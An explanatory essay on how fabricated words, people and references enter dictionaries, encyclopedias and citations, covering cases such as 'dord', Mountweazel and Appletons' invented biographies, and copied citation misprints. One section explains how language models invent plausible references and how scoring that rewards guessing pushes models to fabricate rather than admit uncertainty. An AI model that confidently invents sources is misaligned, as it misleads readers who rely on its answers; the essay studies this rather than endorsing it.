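# How fabricated terms become entrenched in reference works, and what removes them

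## What a fabricated term is and what it means to remove one

A fabricated term is a word, name, title or other label that a reference work records although it corresponds to nothing real. Printed dictionaries have listed words that nobody had ever used, and books of saints have listed martyrs who never lived. More recently, invented books and authors have reached bibliographies through language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some false entries began as printers' errors, others as jokes or traps. A false entry in a trusted work can last for decades because other compilers copy it and few readers have a reason to check it.

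The word *kime* is a small example. In 1808 Sydney Smith, a clergyman and co-founder of the *Edinburgh Review*, published an essay there against Christian missions in India. According to the Carey Center's *Sydney Smith* (2001), the essay drew heavily on the missionaries' own published accounts to make them look unreasonable. Its list of Hindu customs included people who "run kimes through their hands". Smith meant "knives". John Styles, who defended the missions in a reply, thought a kime was an instrument of torture and reproached Smith for not being more shocked by it. Smith answered in 1809 that the word was a misprint and that Styles had invented the instrument himself.

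Wheatley retells the exchange in *Literary Blunders* (1893), a collection of errors. Smith's correction did not remove the word, though. A later collected edition of his essays still has "kimes" in the original passage, and the Project Gutenberg text of Wheatley's book, which Charles Keller made with character-recognition software, has "knise" wherever "kime" should appear.

### Ghost words and their neighbors

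Walter Skeat, a philologist and lexicographer, coined the term *ghost word* in 1886, in his presidential address to the Philological Society in London. The Society was then working on the New English Dictionary, later the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), and Skeat wanted its editor to keep certain forms out. He presented about a hundred examples. hellog's *ghost word* (2025), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes his definition, which limits the term to "such words, or rather forms, as have no meaning whatever". Skeat excluded errors that produce real words, such as a newspaper's report that Sir Robert Peel was out with "fiends shooting peasants", when it meant friends shooting pheasants.

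The phrase "no meaning whatever" needs some care, since ghost words usually come with a definition. Skeat's model example was *abacot*, which Webster's dictionary defined as a cap of state once worn by English kings, in the figure of two crowns. The real word was *by-cocket*, and nobody had used *abacot* to mean anything before the error occurred. The working test is therefore attestation, meaning evidence that someone independent of the reference work used the word with a meaning. Wheatley's gloss on Skeat adds the condition that somebody has registered the word, but he still counts *kime* as a ghost word, although in his account it gets no further than a journal and a quarrel.

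The OED's present definition is wider than Skeat's. As quoted in hellog's *ghost wordOEDで引いてみた* (2025), it covers any word or form that came into existence "by error rather than established usage", and its examples include a wrong definition in a dictionary. A word could fit that description and still be in daily use. Skeat's narrow sense is better for questions about removal because it covers only cases where there was never a word to record, just an error that entered a dictionary as a word and that nobody had used with a meaning.

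Accidents of this kind produce fictitious people as well as words. Baronius's martyrology includes a Saint Xynoris of Antioch, whose name, Wheatley explains, came from a misreading of John Chrysostom. Chrysostom was writing about two martyrs, and *xynoris* means "pair". *Dord* entered Webster's as a word for density because a slip of paper was misfiled.

Other fabricated terms are deliberate. A fictitious entry is one that a work's compilers or contributors invented, often to catch copyists. If a rival reprints an invented word that appears nowhere else, that is evidence of copying. A hoax article is a deliberately deceptive Wikipedia article about something that does not exist. Language models are a third source of fabricated terms, distinct from human error and deliberate invention. Researchers use the word hallucination for plausible but false content that a model produces without intent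 to deceive.

The origin of a fabricated term determines who could reveal that it is false. An editor who plants a trap knows which entry is false and can remove it at any time. A hoaxer also knows, but has a motive to keep quiet. If the term came from a misprint or a hallucination, there may be nobody who knows it is false until someone checks.

New coinages and false statements about real things are easy to confuse with fabricated terms. Someone who makes up a word and uses it to mean something has added to the language, however silly the word. *Beforemath*, formed by analogy with *aftermath*, is not standard, but a reader can see what it means. John Ash's dictionary of 1775 made a false statement about a real word when it derived *curmudgeon* "from the French cœur, unknown, and mechant, a correspondent". Samuel Johnson had credited his own etymology to "an unknown correspondent", and according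 to Wheatley, Ash's copyist mistook this credit for a translation of the French. An editor can remove the absurd etymology and keep the word.

The same distinction applies to the errors of language models. A wrong birthday for a real novelist is a hallucination but not a fabricated term. If a model invents a novelist, the name becomes a fabricated term as soon as a catalogue or encyclopedia includes it.

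### How a language model produces a name for nothing

To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every piece (a word or part of one) that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually followed more probable, and it repeats this process an enormous number of times. After training, only these numbers remain. The model may reproduce a much-repeated passage word for word, but it contains no separate entry for a given book that someone could open and correct. It writes by picking a probable next piece, adding it to the text, and repeating.

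Some systems search the web or a database first and place the pages they find in the model's input before it writes an answer. If an editor corrects a page, the next answer that draws on it can change, whereas a model working from training alone does not change until its developer retrains or adjusts it. Answers based on a search can still be wrong, because the search may return a page that contains the fabricated term, and the model can still add details that appear on no page.

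When someone asks a model without lookup for a book on an obscure subject, the model may invent one. Its training text contains a great deal of evidence about what a reference looks like: a surname, a year, a title with a colon in it, a university press. It may contain very little about which books on that subject exist. Each part of the answer can be probable given the parts before it, even if no such book exists. A misprint such as *kime* looks odd, so readers are more likely to look at it twice, whereas a model's invention tends to look ordinary because the model learned to produce what is ordinary.

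Part of this is statistical. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate about "arbitrary" facts, those whose truth nobody could work out from the training text, such as a stranger's birthday. A model is calibrated if, roughly, 10 percent of the statements to which it gives a 10 percent probability are true. The rate of falsehoods is close to the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Naturalists estimate the number of undiscovered species in a similar way: if many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more that have not been seen at all. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for unseen facts, but it cannot tell them from falsehoods.

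Books and articles tend to be mentioned more than once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, should lead to hallucination about facts of that sort. Yet they noted that invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations, so something besides scarce evidence must contribute to them.

One possible reason language models fabricate terms is the way developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students facing a hard exam. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores will get one that guesses. If the test instead takes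 away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess averages 0.1 minus 0.9, or −0.8, and "I don't know" scores higher. The paper therefore proposes changing the scoring of the tests that dominate the rankings, rather than adding more tests for hallucination.

Training on human preferences can have the same effect. In this phase, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that these people often favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so they may prefer a plausible invention to an admission of ignorance.

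Researchers disagree about how many inventions better training could prevent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof shows only that errors must occur on some inputs, so a model that very rarely invents references is still possible. The same review cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, and that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, at least some inventions occur because training fails to teach models to answer "I don't know" when those signals indicate uncertainty.

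### From origin to removal

A false form does little harm until an authority accepts it. Wheatley repeats a story he got third-hand about some Spaniards who asked the Pope to consecrate a day to Saint Viar. Their only evidence was a stone with the letters S. VIAR. An antiquary recognized the letters as the remains of a Latin inscription to a prefect of the roads, and the saint never entered the calendar. John Jamieson's Scottish dictionary, however, accepted the word *cietezour* from a chronicle. According to James Murray, the editor of the New English Dictionary, the word was a misread form of "citizens". Cassell's *Encyclopædic Dictionary* then copied it from Jamieson without acknowledgment.

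Once the error had been copied, a reader who compared the two dictionaries would have found that they agreed, and might well have taken that as confirmation. Circular sourcing goes a step further. Someone copies a claim from a reference work, and someone else then cites the copy as evidence for the claim.

Age can have a similar effect. In the manuscript of his novel *The Monastery*, Walter Scott wrote of a character who would "nurse thoughts of slaughter", but most editions printed the verb as *morse*. Two readers wrote to the journal *Notes and Queries* with rival etymologies for *morse*, and one argued that a misprint could hardly have gone unchallenged before millions of readers for fifty years. That reader was treating the error's survival time, which is how long it stands before someone flags it, as evidence that the word was real.

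A check can also produce a false positive by flagging a genuine entry as fabricated. Wheatley thought he had found one in *condog*, which a Latin dictionary of 1678 gave as a translation of *concurro*. According to the story, a scribe suggested "concur" and then wrote down the compiler's irritable retort, "condog!" Wheatley pointed out that Henry Cockeram's English dictionary had listed the word in 1623. The earlier listing disproves the story, but it does not show that anyone ever said or wrote *condog* in earnest, because a listing is not itself a use.

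After a fabricated term is detected, an editor can correct the entry at its source in more than one way. Murray left *abacot* out and published an article to justify the omission. Charles Annandale, revising Ogilvie's *Imperial Dictionary*, kept it as an acknowledged error. His twenty-seven-line entry mainly quoted Murray's reasons for rejecting the word, and it included a small picture of an "abacot" copied from the great seal of Henry VII. Skeat disapproved of both the entry and the picture. In the passage that hellog's *ghost word* (2025) reproduces, he urged lexicographers to guard against "any undeserved record" of words that had never existed, and said that the picture belonged under *by-cocket*. Wheatley took Annandale's entry as proof of how hard it is to remove a word once it is in a dictionary.

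That seems a little unfair to Annandale. Anyone who read his twenty-seven lines would have learned that the word was a mistake, whereas someone who had just met *abacot* in an old Webster's would have learned nothing from a silent omission. The picture is harder to defend, since a reader who only glanced at the page would have thought the hat was real. The OED's online edition now has an entry for *abacot*, and hellog's author, who likes ghost words for the history they carry, clearly enjoys the irony.

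The third possible outcome, besides deletion and labeling, is that people start using the word for real. hellog's *ghost word* (2016) says this happens to a minority of such words. When it does, an editor no longer has a fabricated term to remove.

Whichever ending an editor chooses, it applies only to the editor's own work. Murray could keep *abacot* out of his dictionary, but he could not remove it from the copies of Webster's that people already owned. The entries in those books were downstream copies, meaning copies of an entry in another work, database or model that stay unchanged when someone corrects the original. Each owner has to remove them separately. The owner of a book can strike out a line and the owner of a database can delete a record, but a language model that has learned a false name from its training text has no such line or record to find.

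## How false words and people got into printed dictionaries and encyclopedias

The best-documented ghost word is *dord*, because its publisher, G. & C. Merriam (now Merriam-Webster), kept the paper slips that its editors passed from desk to desk as they compiled their dictionaries. Philip Gove, the editor of *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, published the history of the *dord* slips in *American Speech* in 1954. Herbert Morton abridged Gove's account for a book about Webster's Third, and a blog post by Simpson (2009) quotes the abridgment at length.

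### How "D or d" became *dord*

On 31 July 1931 Austin Patterson, who advised Merriam's dictionary on chemistry, sent in a slip that read "D or d, cont/ density". He meant that a capital or small D can be an abbreviation for density. He added "cont", short for "continued", to let the typist know that there would be several such abbreviations at D. The previous edition had listed words and abbreviations together alphabetically, but Merriam was moving the abbreviations to a section at the back for the second edition, so somebody had to separate the two. That sorting was the first check to fail. After a typist had made a working copy of Patterson's slip, the entry went to the editors who handled words.

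An editorial stylist then marked the slip to show what kind of type each part needed. She should have marked "or" for italics, which would have shown that the letters on either side were abbreviations. Instead she drew one wavy line under all four letters, which meant boldface, the type for headwords. Merriam's typists put spaces between the letters of a headword to leave room for stress marks and syllable breaks, so the stylist apparently read "D or d" as *dord* and thought the typist had left out a space. She did nothing about "cont", although it makes no sense after a headword. Someone also added the label "Physics & Chem." to the entry.

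A typist made a fresh copy for the printer on a slip of another color. According to Morton's abridgment, someone should have caught the mistakes at this stage, presumably by comparing the new copy with the old one. In popular accounts, Patterson's original slip had already gone missing, which would explain why nobody went back to it, but it cannot have been lost for good, since an editor found it in the files in 1939. The stylist who received the new copy crossed out "cont", the last sign that the entry had begun as one of a series of abbreviations, and wrote *n.* for noun. Somebody also made the capital D lowercase to follow house style, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *In a Word* (2019).

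The next editor added a pronunciation, which can only have come from the spelling, since nobody had ever said the word. Snopes, a fact-checking site, quotes Gove's remark that the pronunciation gave *dord* "the slap on the back that sent breath into its being". An etymologist should have supplied an origin, but Gove found no evidence that the etymologist ever had a chance to stop the word, and it went forward without an origin. The proofreader, who was "not so alert and suspicious as usual", also missed it. In 1934 *dord* appeared on page 771 as a noun meaning density, between *Dorcopsis*, a small kangaroo, and *doré*, golden in color.

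The people who handled the entry for *dord* checked its form, including its typeface, part of speech and pronunciation, and each assumed that someone earlier had established that it was a word. In Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary*, associate editor Emily Brewster acknowledges that Merriam's files held no example of anyone using it. A rule that no headword could go to the printer without an example of use would have stopped it at any stage. Brewster says that an editor could not really sneak an invented word into the dictionary, partly because the words that get in have evidence of real usage behind them. That is a better reason than her other one, that many people see a definition after it is drafted, because many people also saw *dord*.

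On 28 February 1939 an editor reading through the dictionary noticed that *dord* had no etymology, checked the files and found Patterson's slip. The correction slip was marked "plate change", "imperative" and "urgent", and Smithsonian Magazine reproduces a note from the same year that calls the entry "A ghost word!" Merriam printed the dictionary from metal plates, so deleting an entry left a hole in the column. To fill it, the editors reworded the next entry, which defined a furnace for refining bullion, to make it slightly longer. They also added "density" to the meanings of the abbreviation D, as Patterson had asked eight years before.

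Sources differ on when *dord* disappeared. In Gove's account, corrected books began to appear in 1940. Brewster says that "for some reason" Merriam did not make the change until 1947, and a copy dated 1943 still has the entry. Both dates could be right if the company kept using some uncorrected plates or sheets after 1940, but that is a guess. The publisher took about five years to notice the error and may have taken another eight to remove it, even though it controlled the plates and had marked the job urgent.

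Nobody recalled the faulty copies. The Saturday Evening Post points out that there were more than a dozen years' worth of them. Snopes adds that careless compilers kept printing *dord* in other dictionaries for years afterwards, but it names none of them, so this claim needs better evidence.

### A hyphen, a misreading and a mistranslation

*Dord* was one company's mistake, which the company could find in its own files, but *phantomnation* was the work of several people. In his 1725 translation of the *Odyssey*, Alexander Pope wrote of "the Phantome-nations of the dead", meaning the peoples of the underworld. Richard Paul Jodrell omitted hyphens from compounds as a policy in his *Philology of the English Language* (1820), so he printed *phantomnation* as one word. He defined it as "a multitude of spectres", which is still roughly what Pope meant.

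Later compilers also lost the meaning. Joseph Worcester's dictionary of 1860 has "Phantomnation, illusion. Pope." Webster's of 1864 defines the word as "appearance as of a phantom; illusion" and labels it obsolete and rare. Neither definition mentions a multitude, probably because the compilers no longer saw *nation* in the word and took its ending for the *-ation* of *hallucination*. Both entries cite Pope, which would have persuaded most readers that the word had a respectable source, though anyone who looked up the line in his translation would have found the error. The label "obsolete and rare" also did some harm, since it implied that people had once used the word and explained why nobody had met it lately.

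Several dictionaries listed *feamyng* as the collective noun for ferrets. In *Beyond Language* (1967), Dmitri Borgmann, a writer on word puzzles, traced it to a series of misprints or misread handwriting over centuries: *busyness* became *besyness*, then *fesynes*, then *fesnyng*, then *feamyng*. The word kept its meaning, but readers could no longer see why it applied to ferrets. They had to take it on trust, which was easy to do because people expect collective nouns to be strange. Each copyist changed only a few letters of a word that was already unfamiliar, and once the link with *busyness* had gone, nothing in the word itself could guide a correction.

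Errors of this type seem to have been common. Pearce (1986), in *Ghost Words*, says that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has a list of spurious words, including *abacot*, and that most arose when early lexicographers misread or mistranslated something. Later dictionary makers copied them.

Kenkyūsha's *New Japanese-English Dictionary*, a standard work in Japan, contained a mistranslation for 85 years. The Japanese word *kusege* combines *kuse*, a habit or a vice, with *ke*, hair, and refers to hair that is frizzy or will not lie flat. From the first edition in 1918 to the fourth in 1974, the dictionary translated it as "vicious hair". In a 1983 study of the phrase, Michael Carr suggested that the compilers may have formed it by analogy with their entries for *waraguse*, a bad or vicious habit. The fifth edition, in 2003, changed the translation to "twisted [kinky, frizzy] hair; hair that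 stands up".

Skeat would not have counted "vicious hair" as a ghost word, since both English words are real and so is the Japanese one. It does fit the OED's wider definition, quoted by hellog, which includes wrong definitions. A Tokyo hospital that did cosmetic surgery advertised for a long time in the Asian edition of *Newsweek*, offering to change "kinky or vicious hair" into something lovely and glossy. The advertisement is poor evidence for the phrase, though, because the wording almost certainly came from the dictionary.

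The people who relied on this entry were badly placed to find the mistake. Someone who looks up *kusege* in a Japanese-English dictionary usually doesn't know the English for it. English speakers who laughed at the advertisement would have seen at once that something was wrong, but few of them had any reason to look up *kusege*. In three successive revisions, either no one fluent in English read the English side or the reader missed the mistake. A corrected edition did not come out until twenty years after Carr's article.

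### Entries planted on purpose

The editors of the *New Columbia Encyclopedia* (1975) invented an American photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel (1942–1973), and put her biography on page 1,850. The entry says she came from Bangs, Ohio, and designed fountains before taking up photography. It says she photographed New York City buses, the cemeteries of Paris and rural mailboxes, with the mailbox pictures collected in *Flags Up!*, and died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. The editors also invented Robert Dayton, a blind artist who worked with smells. One of the editors later explained that encyclopedias traditionally included a false entry to catch competitors who copied.

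Mountweazel became well known only in August 2005, when Henry Alford wrote about her in *The New Yorker*, and people now use her surname for any entry of this kind. Alford wrote mainly about a newer one, *esquivalience*, which the *New Oxford American Dictionary* (NOAD) had included since its first edition in 2001. *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005), an article on the Wordorigins site, quotes the definition, "the willful avoidance of one's official responsibilities", and the etymology, which dates the word to the late nineteenth century and derives it, "perhaps", from the French *esquiver*, to dodge.

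An editor caught *dord* because the space for its origin was blank, but *esquivalience* had an etymology, hedged as a careful lexicographer would hedge it. According to the technology writer Gruber (2005), the word came to light after news leaked that NOAD contained a fake entry beginning with *e*, and lexicographers narrowed down the candidates. Erin McKean, the dictionary's chief editor, confirmed it. She said that they had wanted "something highly improbable", a word that could not arise naturally, and conceded that the *l* did not belong there.

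Gruber reports that the trap word *esquivalience* turned up on Dictionary.com, and a China Daily column says that a few online dictionaries, which it doesn't name, copied it. NOAD was easy to copy because Oxford distributed the text electronically. Apple also used it in the Dictionary application in Mac OS X 10.4, so it reached people who had never bought a copy.

A planted entry is good evidence of copying because a rival can't plausibly claim to have arrived at it independently. If two dictionaries define *photosynthesis* in much the same way, one may have copied the other, or both teams may have read the same textbooks. But nobody outside NOAD had used *esquivalience*, so another team could not have come across it in its own reading, and the chance that two teams would independently invent the same thirteen letters with the same meaning is negligible. A rival that lists the word must have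 got it from NOAD, or from another work that got it from there. Similarly, another encyclopedia could include a life of Lillian Mountweazel only if the entry came, directly or indirectly, from the *New Columbia*.

One stolen entry does not show how many others the rival took. If the rival did not copy a trap entry, that does not prove it copied nothing, because it may have skipped that entry. A test Google ran in 2010 gives some idea of how often a trap works. Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using its results, so it made a hundred strange search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", each return a single unrelated page. Nine of the planted results later appeared at the top of Bing's results for the same terms. Nine matches are far too many to put down to chance, but if Google had planted only one result, it would probably have found nothing.

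A court can also accept that copying took place and still rule for the copier. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and a rival publisher had reprinted four of them. The US Supreme Court ruled for the rival because an alphabetical list of names and numbers was not original enough for copyright. In another case, Fred Worth had planted in *The Trivia Encyclopedia* the false claim that the television detective Columbo's first name was Philip, and he sued the makers of Trivial Pursuit when the name appeared as an answer in the game. He lost after they showed that they had gathered facts from several sources and arranged them quite differently.

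Publishers can prove copying without inventing false entries. In 2001 Britain's mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey, obtained a £20 million settlement from the Automobile Association over copied maps. The agency denied planting deliberate mistakes and said it had identified the copies by features of style, such as the width of the roads. Accidental errors can also expose copying. The preface to Chambers's mathematical tables of 1964 describes their known errors as "an uncomfortable trap for any would-be plagiarist". The usefulness of such traps gives editors a reason to leave known errors alone, which is rather worrying for readers.

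Fake entries planted to catch copyists also mislead honest readers, and the inventors seem to have tried to limit the damage by choosing trivial subjects and absurd details. A rival would have been less likely to spot an invented sculptor of ordinary ability who died of pneumonia, but such a plausible entry would have done the public more harm.

Some contributors had other motives. *Zzxjoanw* was the last entry in the dictionary of terms in Rupert Hughes's *Music Lovers' Encyclopedia* of 1903, which defined it as a Māori word for a drum, a fife or a conclusion. Deems Taylor and Russell Kerr kept it when they revised the book in 1939. As Pearce recounts, Philip Cohen showed that the word was false in the journal *Word Ways* in 1976. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Māori could have done so seventy years earlier, because its spelling has no *j*, *x* or *z*. It is uncertain whether Hughes was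 setting a trap or making a joke. John Ciardi was open about inventing *kelemenopy*, which he built from the letters *k* to *p* and put in his *Browser's Dictionary* partly "to see if anyone would notice". It is better described as a coinage than as an admitted ghost word, as Pearce calls it, because Ciardi gave it a meaning and used it in a sentence about Teddy Kennedy's career.

### The invented lives in Appletons' Cyclopædia

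*Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, published in six volumes between 1887 and 1889, covered more than 20,000 people from the United States and several thousand from the rest of the Americas. Readers accepted it as an authority for decades, but a large number of the people in it had never lived. Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles In Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography*, attributes the false entries to a contributor who inserted them. Unlike the Mountweazel entry, they were not the editors' work, as far as anyone knows.

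The way *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography* was produced made it easy to slip in false entries. According to Futility Closet's *Ghost Fame* (2010), the publisher was so eager to include every notable person in the New World that it paid contributors by the word and accepted their submissions uncritically. The articles were unsigned. The volumes listed contributors, but Wikipedia's *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography* notes that the lists omit the writers of many sketches, including the one on President Grover Cleveland. An editor who suspected one article would have had trouble finding out what else the same person had written.

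Jackson Williams (2021), in *Appletons’ Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax*, describes several of the invented lives. In the cyclopaedia, Rudolf Ingulf von Köln (1727–1785) is a German merchant who lived in Mexico, discovered gold in California and published a *Kosmographie von Amerika* in Vienna in 1779, "with charts". One copy supposedly sold for 700 thalers. He is also one of the best German sculptors of his century, with a group of "Indians imploring Spaniards" in Berlin. Lorenz Wenceslas Kerckhove is a friend of the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt and a professor at Leiden who wrote *Surinam in Bildern und Skizzen* (Amsterdam, 1835). Charles-Albert Zénon de Rouvroy is the author of a "very curious" history of Louisiana and the Mississippi Company, which the financier John Law disliked so he had nearly all the copies destroyed.

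These details make the entries harder to check. Humboldt and Law were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found them. The invented books have the places and dates that a bibliographer expects, much like the references that language models make up. A reader who could not find Rouvroy's history already had an explanation, because Law was supposed to have destroyed it. Properly checking an explorer as obscure as von Köln would have meant asking about a book in Vienna and a sculpture in Berlin, which was a lot of work for an editor in New York with thousands of articles to print.

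Nobody knows who the forger was. According to Futility Closet, a 1937 study by Margaret Castle Schindler, a historian at Goucher College, found invented titles in six languages, signs of scientific training and a good knowledge of South American history and geography. Jackson Williams mentions two named contributors who have come under suspicion, a con man called William Charles Tenner and an out-of-work consular agent called Hermann Ritter. Payment by the word is the obvious motive. Other suggestions include a practical joke and a wish to promote the region. Jackson Williams doubts that any of these explains such surreal detail and thinks the writer enjoyed inventing. That seems right about the style. Money may explain why someone invented people, but not why the inventions were so strange, since an entry on a dull merchant would have paid as much per line as one on a sculptor who found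 gold.

John Hendley Barnhart was the first to expose any of the false entries, in the *Journal of the New York Botanical Garden* in September 1919. He identified 14 supposed European botanists who had come to study in Latin America and reprinted their biographies with a commentary. The library-catalogue abstract of Dobson's article dates the discovery to 1909, probably through a misprint, and says 84 forgeries had already been found. Wikipedia lists 47 by 1939 and 144 now, with at least ten more under suspicion. Futility Closet says there are at least 200, and Jackson Williams says nobody has ever quantified them. The figure of 144 is the most useful because it counts identified entries. Even with 200, fewer than one entry in a hundred was false, so readers who tested the work by looking up a few people they knew about would have been satisfied.

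Mountweazel was already in print by 1993, as were two imaginary composers, Guglielmo Baldini and Dag Henrik Esrum-Hellerup, in the first printing of *The New Grove Dictionary of Music and Musicians* (1980). This made it hard to maintain Dobson's view that *Appletons'* was perhaps the only encyclopedia to contain inventions of this kind. *Appletons'* does stand out for the scale of its forgery and for how long the forgery lasted. When the Gale Research Company republished the work in 1968, almost fifty years after Barnhart's article, it removed none of the false biographies and printed no warning, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography*.

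### Dates, and the cases nobody has caught

The dates for these entries are uneven. Publishers record what they print, but they seldom announce what they have taken out.

| Entry | First in print | Detection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *phantomnation* | 1820 (Jodrell) | Date not known | Not an entry in Webster's Third (1961); the OED marks it as an error |
| Invented lives in *Appletons'* | 1887–1889 | From 1919 | None in the 1968 reprint |
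| *zzxjoanw* | 1903 | 1976 | Still in editions of the 1950s |
| "vicious hair" | 1918 | By 1983 | 2003 |
| *dord* | 1934 | 28 February 1939 | From 1940 (Gove); 1947 (Merriam-Webster) |
| Lillian Virginia Mountweazel | 1975 | Known to the editors from the start; widely known from 2005 | Date not known |
| Baldini and Esrum-Hellerup | 1980 | Date not known | Later printings of the same edition |
| *esquivalience* | 2001 | Known to the editors from the start; public in 2005 | Date not known |
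| *feamyng* | Date not known | By 1967 | Date not known |

The average of these figures understates how long false entries normally survive, by an unknown amount, because the table includes only entries that somebody caught. A ghost word that entered a dictionary in the same year as *dord* and is still there undetected would have survived for more than ninety years, but it could not appear in the table.

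The known cases are also probably odder than the unknown ones. *Dord* lacked an etymology, *zzxjoanw* had an impossible spelling, and "vicious hair" made people laugh. A false word with an ordinary spelling, a dull meaning and a plausible French origin would have given nobody a reason to check the files. *Esquivalience* nearly fit that description, and the search for it began only after people who knew the secret leaked it.

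The number of false entries found also depends on who has looked for them. The 14 that Barnhart found were all supposed botanists. In 1939, when the total for *Appletons'* stood at 47, researchers had systematically searched only the letters H and V. The total has roughly tripled since, though the entries found later had all been in the same six volumes since the 1880s.

Brewster's statement that *dord* was Merriam-Webster's only ghost word needs the same caution. At most, it can mean that the company has found no others, and even that is doubtful. Merriam also published *phantomnation* in the 1864 Webster's, and Pearce notes that the company's own Webster's Third gives both words as examples of ghost words.

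## How copying makes an error look confirmed

A reader who doubted *phantomnation* could have looked it up in Jodrell's, Worcester's and Webster's dictionaries and been reassured. But all three entries were based on the same line of Pope, so the second and third added no evidence.

Agreement among dictionaries is stronger evidence that a word is real if their editors researched it separately. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful dictionary has an 80 percent chance of listing a given real word and a 10 percent chance of listing a given false one. Finding the word in one dictionary then multiplies the odds that it is real by eight. Finding it in three multiplies the odds by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, if the editors of each looked for evidence separately. If two of them copied the third without checking, they would have listed the word whether or not it was real, so their entries add no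 evidence and the odds still rise only eightfold. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate research overestimates the odds by a factor of 64.

The reader usually can't tell which of these happened, since compilers seldom admit to copying. Scientific papers contain thousands of misprints, which can expose copying as planted entries did.

### Misprints in scientific citations

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in the volume, page and year of citations to estimate how many scientists copy their references from other papers. Their main example was a famous 1973 paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. By late 2002 other papers had cited it 4,301 times, and 196 of those citations had a misprint. If 196 people had each made their own mistake, most of the misprints would have differed, but there were only 45 different ones, and one wrong page number appeared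 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury explained this with a simple model. In it, each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R, the citer consults the original for the details, and otherwise copies them from that paper. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M.

Let N be the number of citations so far and T the number that are wrong. The next citation can be wrong because the citer makes a new misprint, which has probability M. It can also be wrong because the citer faithfully copies an existing misprint, which has probability (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N. Once the share of wrong citations has settled down, new citations are wrong as often as old ones, so

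T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

and therefore

T/N = M/(R + M − RM).

If everyone consulted the original, R would be 1 and the share of wrong citations would simply be M.

Nobody can observe R directly, but the misprints give an estimate of it. Each of the D different misprints began as somebody's new mistake, so D should be about N × M. Putting D/N in place of M and rearranging gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

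For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, the share of citers who took the citation details from the original is (45/196) × (4,105/4,256), or about 22%.

The model also explains the 78 repetitions. Because a copyist takes the reference from any earlier paper that has it, a misprint that appears in ten papers is ten times as likely to be copied next as one that appears in a single paper. An error that is copied a few times early on therefore tends to become more common than the others, even if it isn't especially plausible.

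In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to twelve well-known physics papers. These papers had 17,879 citations, of which 914 contained misprints, but only 248 of the misprints were distinct. The formula gave values of R from 0.11 to 0.58, though a statistical test found the data consistent with a value of 0.2 for all twelve papers. Simulations that assumed the same R for every paper gave a median of 18 percent and a 95 percent probability that R was below 34 percent. The simulations account for the long time the share of wrong citations takes to settle, and they lowered the estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 0.22 to 0.15. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that scientists copy 70 to 90 percent of their citations.

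### Objections to the estimate

Some critics replied that a scientist may read a paper and still copy the reference from whatever source is handy. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove otherwise, and they count as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source for the reference. The title *Read before you cite!* is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports. But anyone who copies a misprinted reference spreads the error, whether or not they have read the paper.

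Another objection was that some slips are easier to make than others, so several people might make the same one by chance. *Read before you cite!* had put the chance of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. That is far too low, because such a number has only 36 possible one-digit misprints. The later paper uses a more reasonable figure of one in fifty, since a typical reference has over fifty likely misprints. At that rate, the most popular misprint should have appeared about four times among the 196, not 78. Chance could explain the 78 only if a single slip accounted for 40 percent of all slips. This argument rules out chance for the common misprints but is weaker for those that occur only two or three times.

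Some authors also repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next. When Simkin and Roychowdhury counted such repetitions once, the total number of misprints, T, fell from 196 to 157, and the ratio D/T rose from 23 to 29 percent. The Institute for Scientific Information, whose citation index supplied the data, had also introduced errors. Of 88 citations that the index gave as misprinted, 16 were correct in the articles themselves. Simkin and Roychowdhury treated these errors as tolerable noise. If the same proportion of misprints in the Kosterlitz and Thouless citations were index errors, and all of those were repeats, allowing for both problems would bring the ratio to about 35 percent, which would still mean that most citers had copied.

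Earlier studies of copied wording gave mixed results. In one case that Simkin and Roychowdhury review, Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions into a passage they quoted from Ortega. Six of the seven later papers that cited them and quoted the passage had all three distortions. Broadus, however, looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, and only 34 (23 percent) repeated the mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury's plausible guess is that many of the others copied a correct version from somewhere else.

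Misprints misled even Simkin and Roychowdhury. They had worked with a dataset of citations to the journal *Physical Review D* that seemed to cover 24,295 papers, but 5,735 of these "papers" were misprinted citations, as they explain in a footnote to *Theory of citing* (2011). Each different misprint had its own record, so misprints made up almost a quarter of the list but only about 5 percent of the citations. These non-existent papers had three citations each on average, so a rule requiring more than one citation per entry would have let many of them through.

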